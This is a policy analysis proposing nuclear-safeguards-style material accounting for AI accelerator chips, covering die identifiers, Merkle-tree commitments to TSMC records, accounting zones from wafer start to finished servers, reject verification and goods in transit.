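Altering an ECID is difficult because the fuses change in only one direction. Microchip's *Data Registers (DRs)* describes a fuse-based identity register in which unprogrammed bits read as zero and users write only the ones. On a chip like that, an attacker could change 0101 to 0111 but not to 0011. The attacker could spoil an identifier by blowing extra fuses, but could not change it to an arbitrary number.

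Cankaya explains that to do that, the attacker would have to remove the packaging, rebuild part of the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip. He expects that a laboratory could detect the repackaging. He also suggests looking for traces of acid, though he found no published work demonstrating this test for tampering.

Falsifying the reading may be easier. A small circuit hidden between the test pins and the chip could return an identifier copied from another accelerator. The identifier is not secret, so a correct reading does not prove that it came from the right chip. Inspectors would need to use their own readers, examine the wiring on some boards and look for identifiers that appear in two places. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, because making tampering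 impossible is unrealistic. An ECID checked in this way fits that standard better than a printed label does.

Two-die packages are harder to account for because each die should have its own identifier. Designers have to build in access to a die inside a larger assembly, and IEEE (2019) has a separate standard for testing dies in three-dimensional stacks. If only one die in a finished accelerator can be read from outside, the packaging plant's record is the only routine evidence of the other die's identity.

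### What is known about TSMC's records

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's Blackwell dies, could in principle supply a list of every die it has made. Cankaya writes that all modern processors have unique identifiers burned into them and that TSMC "most definitely" has an archive of its chips. He gives weaker evidence for these two claims than for how the identifiers work.

The standard he cites, IEEE (2013), defines test circuitry that "may be built into" a chip, but does not require an identifier in every processor. When it came out, the chair of its working group predicted only that most digital chips would have an ECID about five years after the standard gained a foothold. An article in the magazine Asterisk about a possible chip registry reports that manufacturers already tag advanced AI chips with unique numbers that are "relatively hard to remove", but does not specify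 whether those numbers are in fuses or on the casing.

Cankaya infers that the archive exists. He quotes no TSMC document, and elsewhere in the piece he writes that the company has the records "in all likelihood". He reasons that a manufacturer needs to track individual dies to investigate low yields and faults. This is plausible, since engineers who could not trace a bad die to its wafer would struggle to correct the process. But it does not establish how long TSMC keeps the data, whether the data cover every AI chip, or whether TSMC's customers hold some of the data instead.

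### Committing to the records

Even if the archive exists, an insider working with smugglers might delete the entries for diverted chips from its list. Cankaya notes that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. He proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment, a short value that reveals nothing about the individual chips but would expose any later change to the list.

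The method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two different records with the same fingerprint. TSMC would hash each chip's record, combine the results in pairs, hash each pair and continue until one value remained. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. For four records with hashes h1 to h4, and a hash function H, the calculation is

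root = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

A change to the third record would change h3, then the hash of the second pair, then the root. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without revealing the batch's size. To prove later that the third record was in the original list, the company would show an inspector that record, h4 and the hash of the first pair. The inspector could recalculate the root without seeing the other three records. For a list of about a million chips, the proof would take 20 hashes. Cankaya notes that web browsers already depend on the same structure to check public logs of website security certificates.

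A commitment shows that nobody has changed the list since publication, but not that the list was complete. Cankaya considers an incomplete list contrived, because someone would have had to plan secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That argument is fair for chips made in the past, but once governments used the list to enforce limits, they would have a reason to keep some wafers off it from the start. Only measurements at the fab could find the omission.

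A published root also gives no total, so a verifying body would need confidential access to the number of chips and their models to enter production in the accounts. Cankaya suggests that inspectors with clearance could see the individual entries if necessary. He also acknowledges that the commitment covers what TSMC made, and that finding out where the chips went is harder.

### When nuclear accounting begins and ends

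Under the IAEA model agreement, full nuclear safeguards start after mining, when material pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a state imports material at that stage or a later one. For material at an earlier stage, the state only has to tell the IAEA about imports, and about exports to states without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for non-nuclear use.

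Before an operator can stop accounting for material it considers useless, the IAEA must determine that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is unusable for any relevant nuclear activity, or cannot practicably be recovered. For exports, the IAEA ends safeguards in the sending state once the receiving state has taken responsibility for the material. Material occasionally comes back after safeguards on it have ended. The reporting format has no code for this, so the IAEA handbook advises the state to record it as an accidental gain, with a note explaining what happened.

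Exemption means that a state may, at its own request, leave material that is still usable outside normal safeguards. Some exemptions depend on use, such as gram quantities in instrument sensors. Others depend on quantity, with limits for the state as a whole. These limits include one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, using the weighting formula, and ten metric tons of natural uranium. The operator still records exempted material, and must either store it apart from safeguarded material or bring it back under safeguards.

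### Where chip accounts could begin

The nuclear starting point is roughly where material becomes suitable for the uses that matter. Chip production has three candidates, and each leaves a different gap:

| Starting point | What the accounts would include | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Every wafer that the fab begins to process | Working dies that the fab reports as defective, since the wafer count says nothing about individual dies |
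| Wafer test | Each die, with its identifier and test result | Whole wafers that leave before the test, and good dies with false test results |
| Final test | Finished packages of a known model | Good dies that go to an undeclared packaging plant |

Wafer test is the closest match to the nuclear rule, because it is when someone first knows that a die works and can give it an identity. Starting there would leave unfinished wafers outside the accounts, so the fab would also need to report how many wafers it started, shipped and scrapped. This would be a lighter duty, like the notices for early-stage uranium, and comparing wafers with dies would be part of the fab's yield accounting. A country without a fab would start its accounts with imported dies, packages or complete servers.

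### Where they could end

Running a chip does not consume it. An accelerator that has worked for five years can usually go on working, so chip accounts need a different end point from fuel. The nearest equivalent of "practicably irrecoverable" is destruction that an inspector has verified, whatever the method. The alternatives are cheaper but leave larger gaps:

- If accounting ended at the first sale, nobody would follow the chip when the buyer resold it.
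- If it ended when the owner wrote the chip off, a repaired or merely outdated chip could return to use unseen.
- If it ended after a fixed number of years, someone could collect old chips in an unregistered data center.

An operator could also defeat verified destruction by putting a good chip's label on a dead one, having the dead one destroyed and keeping the good one. Reading the die identifiers first would prevent this, but a dead chip may not respond. The inspector would then have to rely on the outer markings, the linked records and perhaps a laboratory examination of a few samples. Failed chips awaiting destruction could go on a separate list, as retained nuclear waste does, so that they stay under control without counting as working stock.

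### Exempting small holdings and weak chips

An exemption for small holdings would spare universities and small companies a lot of paperwork. But if the limit applied to each holder, a large buyer could stay under it by splitting its purchases among shell companies. With an illustrative limit of 16 accelerators, 1,000 shell companies could keep 16,000 outside the accounts. A national cap, as in the nuclear rules, would reduce that number. For example, a state might be allowed to exempt 5,000 accelerators in total, provided that it kept a list of the holders and returned chips to the accounts when they moved into a larger data center.

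One question about weak chips is how many someone could combine. Ansari points out that US export controls use performance thresholds, which rest on the assumption that restricted buyers cannot get the same computing power by combining weaker chips, and that the controls do nothing to verify this. Asterisk's proposed registry would leave out the chips in cars and appliances, as well as gaming chips that are powerful but have slower connections to other chips.

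Ordinary consumer devices are expensive to combine, which provides some protection. Asterisk estimates, in what it calls speculative math, that matching the computing power used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, while training the same model on specialized chips cost less than $1 million when the article appeared, and training on the laptops was not technically feasible. This protection is much weaker for a data center chip just below the threshold, because its maker designed it to work in large groups.

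The threshold also has to apply to the right unit. If it applied to each die, a manufacturer could package two exempt dies together and sell an accelerator that exceeded the limit but stayed outside the accounts. Applying it to the finished package would close that gap, but the accounts would then have to include dies from wafer test onward, before anyone knew for certain which package they would go into.

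## Drawing zones in chip fabs and packaging plants

No published proposal appears to divide the route from blank wafer to finished accelerator into accounting zones. The layout below is extrapolated from the safeguards criteria and, where possible, follows records the plants already keep.

### From blank wafer to finished package

Production begins at wafer start, when the fab releases blank wafers into the line. They travel in closed carriers, usually up to 25 at a time, and each wafer has its own number. Machines build the circuits in hundreds of steps over roughly three months. The fab has custody throughout, and its production-control software logs where each carrier is and which wafers staff have scrapped.

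Inspectors could count these wafers without stopping the line by freezing the software's list at an agreed moment and checking a random selection of carriers against it. They should expect a large stock, since a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 3,000 in process.

Establishing what is on the wafers is harder. One line may make both phone processors and accelerators, so a fab could start accelerator wafers under a phone chip's product code. The fab would therefore have to declare the chip design for every wafer start, not only those for accelerators. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests taking fabricated chips apart to infer their performance and check that chips are not improving in forbidden ways. Inspectors could use the same method on samples from supposedly exempt wafers.

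Wafer test produces the first record of individual dies, a wafer map that lists the test result for each position. The fab may do the testing itself or use a contractor. Failed dies stay on the wafer with the good ones.

Tested wafers may then be stored at the fab, the contractor or the packaging plant. Wccftech's *NVIDIA First Arizona-Made Blackwell Wafer Exposes a Hidden Weakness* describes the next step as slicing the wafer into dies for mounting. A machine uses the wafer map to pick out the good dies and leaves the rejects on the adhesive film that held the wafer during cutting. Rejects therefore become separate objects only at this stage, which may happen at the packaging plant rather than the fab that made them.

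NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators combine two large dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to the trade site I-Connect007. TSMC joins them using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the dies and memory side by side on a finely wired layer and mounts that layer on a base. The packaging plant holds all these parts, and its assembly records can link each package to its dies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that no alternative to TSMC's packaging currently matches its scale or yield, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory.

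At final test, the plant powers up each package and sorts those that pass into product grades. The plant records the results in a test log and soon afterward makes a shipping list. The chip's designer may already own the packages while the plant still holds them, but zones should follow custody rather than ownership, since the plant is the one that can show the goods to an inspector.

### A route that crosses borders

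The fab and the packaging plant may be in different countries. In October 2025, NVIDIA and TSMC announced the first production Blackwell wafer made in the United States, at TSMC's Fab 21 near Phoenix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. The chips still had to go to Taiwan for completion. I-Connect007 reported at about that time that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan. The packaging company Amkor was working with TSMC on a plant in Arizona that would probably open in 2027 or 2028.

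A wafer on this route moves from one set of accounts to another before its dies become accelerators. If the fab tests the wafer in Arizona, the exporter can declare how many good dies it has. If testing happens in Taiwan, the exporter can declare only the wafer's number and how many die sites it has, and the importer has to report the test results. Both sides would need to use the same wafer numbers and agree on who first records individual dies.

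### Four zones and their measurement points

The product comes to rest after wafer test, before packaging and after final test. Boundaries at these places give four accounting zones:

- Wafer processing runs from wafer start to the end of wafer test.
- The tested-die store holds tested wafers, loose dies and rejected dies, and includes the cutting of wafers.
- Packaging and test runs from the issue of dies to the result of final test.
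- Finished goods holds packages that are ready to ship, and packages that customers have sent back.

The zones need the following key measurement points:

| Point | Zone or boundary | Kind | What the plant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Into wafer processing | Flow | Blank wafers entering the line, by design |
| 2 | Wafer processing | Inventory | Wafers in process |
| 3 | Out of wafer processing | Flow | Wafers scrapped or taken for engineering before test |
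| 4 | Wafer processing to die store | Flow | Tested wafers, with a result for each die |
| 5 | Tested-die store | Inventory | Good dies, loose or on wafers |
| 6 | Tested-die store | Inventory | Rejected dies |
| 7 | Out of the die store | Flow | Rejected dies destroyed |
| 8 | Die store to packaging | Flow | Good dies issued for assembly |
| 9 | Packaging and test | Inventory | Dies and packages in process |
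| 10 | Packaging and test | Inventory | Failed packages |
| 11 | Out of packaging and test | Flow | Failed packages destroyed |
| 12 | Packaging to finished goods | Flow | Packages that pass final test |
| 13 | Finished goods | Inventory | Packages in store |
| 14 | Out of finished goods | Flow | Packages shipped |
| 15 | Into finished goods | Flow | Packages returned by customers |
| 16 | Die store and finished goods | Flow | Engineering samples sent out or returned |

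If a contractor tests the wafers at another site, the fab's zone would end at its shipping dock and the contractor would need its own zone. If the fab and the packaging plant both store tested dies, each store would need a separate account.

Engineering samples are early parts that designers and customers use for development. Many are working accelerators, so each should stay in the accounts under a named holder, with a date for its return or destruction. The plant should record a returned package under its original identifier. If it sends a replacement, it should record a new shipment, because otherwise the customer could have two chips while the accounts show one.

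### An illustrative balance

Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 die sites each. At wafer test, 42,000 dies pass and the fab rejects 18,000. The packaging plant puts 40,000 good dies into 20,000 two-die packages, of which 19,000 pass final test. The other 2,000 good dies stay in the die store. All the zones start empty, the plants have not yet destroyed or shipped anything, and the table counts every site as a die:

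| Zone | Dies in | Dies out | Dies still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Tested-die store | 60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 (2,000 good, 18,000 rejected) |
| Packaging and test | 40,000 | 38,000 | 2,000 (in 1,000 failed packages) |
| Finished goods | 38,000 | 0 | 38,000 (in 19,000 good packages) |
| Total | | | 60,000 |

All 60,000 sites are accounted for. If the counts match the last column, the inventory difference is zero in each zone.

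The die count is realistic for a large accelerator. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the partial dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a die of 800 square millimeters, roughly the size that AnandTech gives for Blackwell, the result is about 88 − 24 = 64. Slightly larger dies and an unusable rim would bring the figure close to 60.

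The yields, 70 percent at wafer test and 95 percent at final test, are harder to check. TSMC and NVIDIA do not appear to publish theirs for these chips, and press reports may give only comparisons. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024), for example, ranks one site above another. In the simplest textbook model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. For a die of 8 square centimeters, the model gives a yield of 70 percent at about 0.045 defects per square centimeter and 45 percent at 0.1. Real yields can exceed this because manufacturers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The example's yields are therefore assumptions, and an inspector could not reject a declared figure just because it looked low.

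### One zone per plant

A simpler design would treat the fab as one zone and the packaging plant, including its die store, as another. If the packaging plant received tested wafers and reported only what it shipped, stored and discarded, its account would show 60,000 dies arriving, 38,000 in good packages, 2,000 in stock and 20,000 lost. The figures would balance, but the verifying body would not know how many of the lost dies had failed at wafer test and how many in assembly. Separate accounts solve a similar problem at nuclear fuel plants. They also help keep a large store from masking a small loss there, but that is a much weaker reason to divide a chip plant because people can count dies exactly.

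Separate zones make it harder to hide a theft with a false entry. Suppose someone steals 100 good dies from the store. In a plant with one zone, a single entry for 100 dies broken in assembly would hide the theft. If the store and the assembly line are separate zones, the store has 1,900 good dies but its records show 2,000. To hide the shortage, someone on the line would have to sign for 100 dies that never arrived and then record them as broken. This protection is limited when both zones belong to one company, as they may at TSMC, because a manager could order both entries.

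Four zones would also give outsiders more detail about yields and production times. One zone per plant would probably be enough for a small packaging company that receives good dies and assembles them immediately. A separate zone is most useful where large numbers of tested dies wait for weeks.

### Good dies recorded as rejects

Even the four-zone balance depends on the test results being true. Suppose 43,000 dies passed, but someone at the fab recorded 1,000 of them as failures. The books would still show 42,000 good dies and 18,000 rejects, which add up to 60,000. If the verifying body accepted the reject figure without a count, the 1,000 working dies could leave as scrap and the balance would still close.

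Those dies could make up to 500 packages, or about 475 if 95 percent passed final test. The real yield would be 71.7 percent and the declared yield 70 percent. A sudden drop of 1.7 percentage points might attract attention, but yields change as a process matures, and if a fab understated them from the first wafer, there would be no accurate baseline for comparison.

Hiding even one die per wafer can add up to a significant quantity at industrial scale. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Successfully Ships First Batch*, an unconfirmed press report, put the site's first batch at 20,000 wafers for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. If every wafer had carried accelerator dies and the fab had hidden one from each, it would have had 20,000 dies, enough for 10,000 two-die packages. That is the low end of the range Baker used for a serious violation. The true figure for this batch would be lower because it included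 Apple's processors.

Hidden dies must still be packaged with memory to become accelerators, and the shortage of advanced packaging makes that harder. If the packages in the example used eight memory stacks each, like Blackwell, 500 extra packages would need 4,000 stacks on top of the 160,000 for the declared ones. Only three companies make the memory, so a verifying body could compare their deliveries with the packaging plant's declarations. The check would be inexact, because the plant might say the extra 2.5 percent was damaged.

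False failures at final test need even closer attention, because someone who recorded 500 good packages as failures would have 500 working accelerators without having to package any chips in secret.

### Checking the rejects

The simplest defense is to treat rejects as stock. In the example, if someone had removed 1,000 rejected dies, a count at point 6 would find 17,000 against a book figure of 18,000. Leaving the rejects on their adhesive film would make the count easier, because the inspector could compare each film with its wafer map. Only the rejects' positions should still hold dies.

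A careful thief would put scrap from another product in the gaps. Inspectors would therefore need to read identifiers where possible and retest a sample. If 1,000 of the 18,000 recorded rejects actually work, the chance that a random sample of n dies includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − (17/18)^n

Retesting a sample of 41 dies gives inspectors about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one good die that was declared dead. They should draw the sample from the whole list of dies, not from a few wafers. A fab could hide about 1,000 good dies by declaring 24 ordinary wafers completely dead. If inspectors then retested three wafers chosen from 1,000, they would have only about a 7 percent chance of picking one of those 24.

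Dies are easier to retest before they are cut from the wafer, but the retest has to happen before anyone can remove the good ones. The inspectors would also need an agreed test program, because a fab can make dies fail by tightening the test limits. A die that is too slow for the best product may still be useful for AI, so the accounts should count slow but working dies as good stock and treat a die as a reject only if it can't do useful work.

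A count shows only which rejects are present that day, and a reject can still leave later unless it is destroyed. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would treat broken and defective AI chips as functional until its verification body had certified their destruction. States could not destroy chips without oversight or salvage components without permission. The same rule would suit dies that fail at wafer test, which might otherwise be dropped from the records before anyone classified them as chips.

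Baker suggests having inspectors watch the destruction and unattended surveillance equipment record it. He mentions an alternative, a compulsory storage period long enough for chips to become unusable or obsolete before disposal. That would suit a fab that wants to keep rejects for fault analysis, but someone would have to keep a secure count of the stored chips for years. Destroying rejects in regular batches would leave less time for anyone to swap them.

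### Existing proposals for fab inspections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes several ways to monitor chip production. Companies would register their key facilities with a central verifier and keep chain-of-custody records of each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. At the fabs, inspectors would use visits, inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and is not making or distributing chips without authorization.

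In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of fab inspections and the registry as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological obstacle. They expect that governments could design and introduce fab inspections in less than a year. They rate chain of custody as "Medium", meaning that it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year, and estimate that it would take one to three years to design and introduce.

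These ratings assume a worldwide political effort comparable to the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Their strongest argument is the small number of sites, since fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. However, a high rating for inventory audits does not settle whether inspectors could tell a defective die from a working one falsely recorded as a reject. Chain-of-custody records would not settle this either, because they can track a die's movements accurately even when its test result is false.

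Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight other proposals, of which three include fab inspections and six include tracking chip production. Tracking that starts from the manufacturer's own list of good dies would miss any good dies the manufacturer left off.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. They note that a fab could evade inspection by concealing manufacturing capacity. This estimate could expose a declaration far above what the plant could produce, but it would not reveal 1,000 dies hidden out of 60,000, because a fab can always claim that it ran below capacity or had poor yields.

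Baker's measures are better suited to finding undeclared wafers. He proposes instruments on the machines, checks for undeclared purchases of materials or equipment, and inspections that compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms. These measures would support the wafer count at point 1, though none of them would show whether a particular die works.

The form of the agreement also affects the incentive to cheat. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to verify that they make no more than a set number of chips. If such a cap applied only to working chips, a fab with better yields than expected could appear to stay under it by reporting some working chips as defective. A cap on wafer starts would remove that incentive but allow more chips as yields improved.

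### Yield as a trade secret

A manufacturer could object that these accounts would expose its yield. Competitors could use the figure to estimate its costs, and customers could use it to negotiate prices. A government might also regard yields as sensitive, because anyone who knew both yields and the number of wafers could estimate how many accelerators the country can make.

A special area, like those that nuclear safeguards allow around commercially sensitive process steps, could protect the fab's methods, since inspectors would not need to see how the machines work. But anyone could still calculate the yield from the number of wafers that enter and good dies that leave.

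Sampling would also reveal the yield to inspectors. Complete results for 20 random wafers would give them 1,200 test results. If failures were independent, that would be enough to estimate a 70 percent yield to within about 3 percentage points. Counting every die as good until it was destroyed would avoid declaring how many had passed, but inspectors could estimate that from the number destroyed.

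The more realistic approach is to let a few inspectors learn the yield and restrict what they can pass on. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting inspectors' access. The detailed chip accounts could stay at the plant, and the verifying body could tell other governments only whether each zone's balance closed. Any totals that must leave the site could combine several months or several products. The fab could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each wafer map when it tests the wafer, so that it cannot rewrite the results before an inspection.

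The drawback of these limits is that other governments would have to trust inspectors whose figures they could not check. Rotating teams from rival countries might help, but more people would know the secret. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that would halt production at any fab whose output inspectors could not track, which would give a reluctant manufacturer a strong reason to disclose its yield in confidence. But they assess only technical feasibility, and the government that hosts the fab would still have to agree to the regime.

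## Drawing zones for server builders, distributors and goods in transit

After final test, an accelerator may pass through several companies before it is used in a data center. A module maker mounts the package on a board, and a server builder fits the boards into a machine with processors, memory, power supplies and cooling. Some builders are contract manufacturers, which make servers to other companies' designs. The brand that sells the server may have built it or only put its name on it. Large cloud companies often buy directly from the builder or the brand. Smaller customers tend to buy from distributors, which stock goods from several brands, or from resellers, which may order a server only once they have a buyer for it.

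Other companies handle the goods without buying them. Freight forwarders book flights and trucks and combine shipments at their own depots. Bonded warehouses hold imports under customs supervision before duty is paid, and the goods can leave for a third country without entering the local market. One firm may do several of these jobs. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, mentions traders and system integrators who buy chips and servers in Singapore and ship them on.

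Mounting a package on a board doesn't change the number of packages, so there is no yield to dispute on this part of the route. Accounting is still difficult because the chips are hidden inside boxes, many companies hold a few of them, and a large share may be in transit on any given day. The design below, like the one for fabs, is extrapolated from the safeguards criteria.

### Custody and title

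Custody means physically holding a chip, and title means owning it. A cloud company may buy accelerators from the designer and have them delivered to a server builder that never owns them. A bank may own servers that a customer leases. Under some sales contracts, title passes when the carrier loads the goods. Traders can also sell the same pallet twice in a week without moving it from the warehouse.

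Custody should define the zone here too, because both tests for an area depend on someone being able to observe transfers and count the stock. If legal title defined it, each of the pallet's two sales would count as a shipment and a receipt that no inspector could observe. An owner's stock might also be spread over six sites in four countries, with most of the sites run by other companies.

There is a reasonable case for title, because owners usually decide where goods go and leave a trail of contracts and tax records. US export law also takes the buyer into account. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs its export controls, requires a license for shipments of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China and certain other places. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads this phrase to include purchasers, even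 when the goods are going to someone else. But export law also takes possession into account. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new control on data centers that applies to later transfers whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale.

Each chip would belong to the zone of whoever holds it, and its record would also name the owner and the intended user. A sale without a delivery would change the owner named in the record but not the zone's total, much like rebatching in nuclear accounts. A distributor would need no zone for servers it sells but has the builder send straight to the customer, though its invoices would give inspectors a third record to compare with the builder's and the customer's.

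Custody works less well as a basis for drawing zones around forwarders, which hold cartons but have no legitimate reason to open them. A forwarder can account for the cartons by carton and seal number and use the sender's figure for the contents, as reactor operators use the shipper's figure for most of their fuel.

### Zones for large companies

| Holder | Zone | Flow points | Inventory points |
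|---|---|---|---|
| Large module or server builder | One per site | Packages and modules in; modules and servers out; failed parts returned or destroyed | Parts store; assembly and test; finished servers; failed parts |
| Large distributor | One per warehouse | Servers and cartons in and out; customer returns | Main store; returns area |
| Bonded warehouse or forwarder's depot | One per site where goods stay | Sealed cartons in and out | Storage bays |
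| Small resellers and integrators | One shared zone | Goods entering or leaving the group | Each member's premises |

One zone is enough for a server builder's site because it has no step like the conversion of dies into packages. In an illustrative quarter, a builder starts with 4,000 packages and receives 16,000. It ships 1,900 servers with eight packages each, which takes 15,200 off its books, and returns 120 failed packages to the manufacturer. It should have 4,680 left. A count finds 4,672, with 2,400 in the parts store, 800 on the assembly line and 1,472 in 184 finished servers. The eight missing packages would fill one server, so investigators would first look for a server that left without paperwork.

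A distributor needs its own zone because it splits large deliveries into many small ones. The server builder's accounts end at the distributor's loading dock, and without a count there, a verifying body would have to trace each sale through the distributor's invoices. Distributors also take back unwanted servers. Staff should check returns before restocking them, because a customer could keep the accelerators and return the rest of the machine.

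The verifying body should consider sales as well as stock when deciding which companies are large, because a reseller that never has more than ten servers on the premises could still sell a thousand a year. The IAEA's agreement with Iran similarly limits inspections at small sites by "content or annual throughput, whichever is greater".

### Grouping small resellers

Hundreds of small resellers would produce hundreds of balances, many of them for a handful of chips. Nuclear safeguards avoid this by grouping small holders, known as locations outside facilities, in a catch-all area, which the IAEA can accept if the grouping is consistent with its verification needs. For each location, the state supplies the user's name and address, a general description of the use, and the accounting procedures. An area outside facilities that holds no more than five effective kilograms, and handles no more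 than that in a year, may receive one routine inspection a year, normally with a week's notice.

A country's small resellers could share a zone on this model. Each would register its premises and keep a list of the accelerators it held, and the national authority would file one balance for the group. Members would not report sales to one another, which saves most of the paperwork but also means that a loss can no longer be tied to one holder. The following figures, again invented, show a group with three members:

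| Reseller | Opening count | Received from outside the group | Shipped outside the group | Closing count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Group | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

The group should have 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 accelerators but has 60. Reseller A says it sold 60 to B, but B says only 50 arrived and that it passed 45 of them to C. Either A or B could be lying, or a courier could have stolen the ten. In separate zones, A would have reported shipping 60 and B receiving 50 at the time of the sale. In a shared zone, inspectors learn of the disagreement at the annual count, after both companies have had months to adjust their invoices. Chip identifiers would show which ten accelerators are missing, but the last reported event for each would be its entry into the group.

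Some limits would reduce this drawback. The rules could cap the group's total stock and move any member whose sales grew past the threshold to its own zone. All members should count on the same day, so that they cannot lend one another servers, and inspectors should give much less than a week's notice. The nuclear agreement also guards against split shipments by requiring states to give notice of several small shipments to the same country if they total more than one effective kilogram within three months. A chip regime could likewise add up each reseller's purchases over three months, though this would not catch a buyer who used a different shell company for every order.

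### Who answers for goods in transit

A chip being shipped from one zone to another is in neither zone while it travels. Nuclear safeguards handle this problem in international transfers by making one state responsible for the material at every moment. Under the IAEA's agreement with Iran, which follows the INFCIRC/153 model, the sending and receiving states choose the point at which responsibility passes, which must be no later than the material's arrival at its destination. A third country does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory or travels on its ships or aircraft.

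The exporting state gives notice of any shipment above one effective kilogram, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. The notice identifies the material, the area it will leave, the destination country, the approximate dates and the point at which responsibility will pass. An importing state with the same kind of agreement sends its own notice, including the date and place of unpacking. Inspectors may check and seal the material before departure and check it again on unpacking, but they must not delay the shipment. A state must send a special report at once if it has reason to believe that material may have been lost on the way, or if there is a significant delay.

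These rules determine which government is responsible, but chip accounting also needs a rule for which company's books include the goods. Suppose a builder ships 100 servers containing 800 accelerators on June 28. The builder and the receiving company both count their stock on June 30, while the servers are in transit, and the servers arrive on July 9.

| Rule | Sender's books on June 30 | Receiver's books on June 30 | Main weakness |
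|---|---|---|---|
| Sender keeps the chips until the receiver confirms receipt | 800 more than it can show | Match its stock | The sender can pass off a theft from its own store as goods on the road |
| Receiver takes the chips at dispatch | Match its stock | 800 more than it can show | The sender can dispatch empty boxes and clear its own books |
| Chips enter a transit account with a time limit | Match its stock | Match its stock | Nobody can easily count the goods, and a thief has until the deadline |

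The transit account is the best of these for chips, because an inspector at either site can expect the count to match the books exactly. The other two rules oblige the inspector to accept shipping papers in place of 800 accelerators. But the sender should still be answerable for the goods until the receiver confirms their arrival, since otherwise nobody would have a strong reason to chase a late truck. A transfer would then work as follows:

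1. The receiver tells the verifying body that it has ordered the goods and expects them.
2. The sender records the dispatch, with the chips' identifiers, the seal numbers, the carrier and a due date.
3. The receiver checks the delivery and confirms it, which moves the chips from the transit account to its own zone.
4. If the due date passes without confirmation, the sender files a special report.

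The receiver's message in the first step corresponds to the importing state's notice. It stops a sender from naming a company that has never heard of the order, but it does not help if the company is a front.

Baker's sketch also has a time limit for chips in transit. The right length depends on the route, but seven days by air and 45 by sea would be plausible starting points. A longer limit reduces false alarms from port congestion but gives a thief a longer head start. US export law recently set a similar limit for another purpose. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that shipments already on their way when a new rule appeared could be completed under the old rules within 30 days.

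Carriers would also need a rule for stops, because otherwise a trader could leave servers in a bonded warehouse for months and call them goods in transit. If a consignment stays anywhere for more than, say, three days, or if anyone opens it or changes its destination, it should leave the transit account and enter the zone of the company holding it. The nuclear agreement similarly treats a separate storage installation as its own facility. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* notes that a chip cannot report its location while it is switched off or in storage, so location checks based on signal timing can't replace this rule.

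### Counting chips inside sealed servers

A warehouse clerk who records "100 servers, 800 accelerators" has usually counted 100 boxes and multiplied by eight. The reliability of the accelerator count depends on what the clerk checked.

Reading carton labels is the cheapest method. Staff scan each box, compare the number with the shipping list and look at the seal. This finds missing and extra cartons, but an empty carton with the right label passes. Weighing the cartons would reveal empty ones, but not a server whose accelerators had been replaced with scrap metal.

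Opening a sample takes longer. An inspector breaks the seal, removes the server's cover, counts the modules, reads the serial numbers on the boards and applies a new seal. If ten of the 100 servers contain no accelerators and inspectors open 20 at random, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one server is empty, the chance is 20 percent. A dummy module with a convincing serial number could go undetected even in an opened server.

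Inspectors would learn the most by powering up the server. Its management software can list the model and identity of each accelerator, which would expose dummies and older chips in newer casings. But the software could return a false list, so inspectors would need their own readers for at least some machines. Powering up is also impractical in most warehouses, because large AI systems need a lot of power and often liquid cooling. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang once said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

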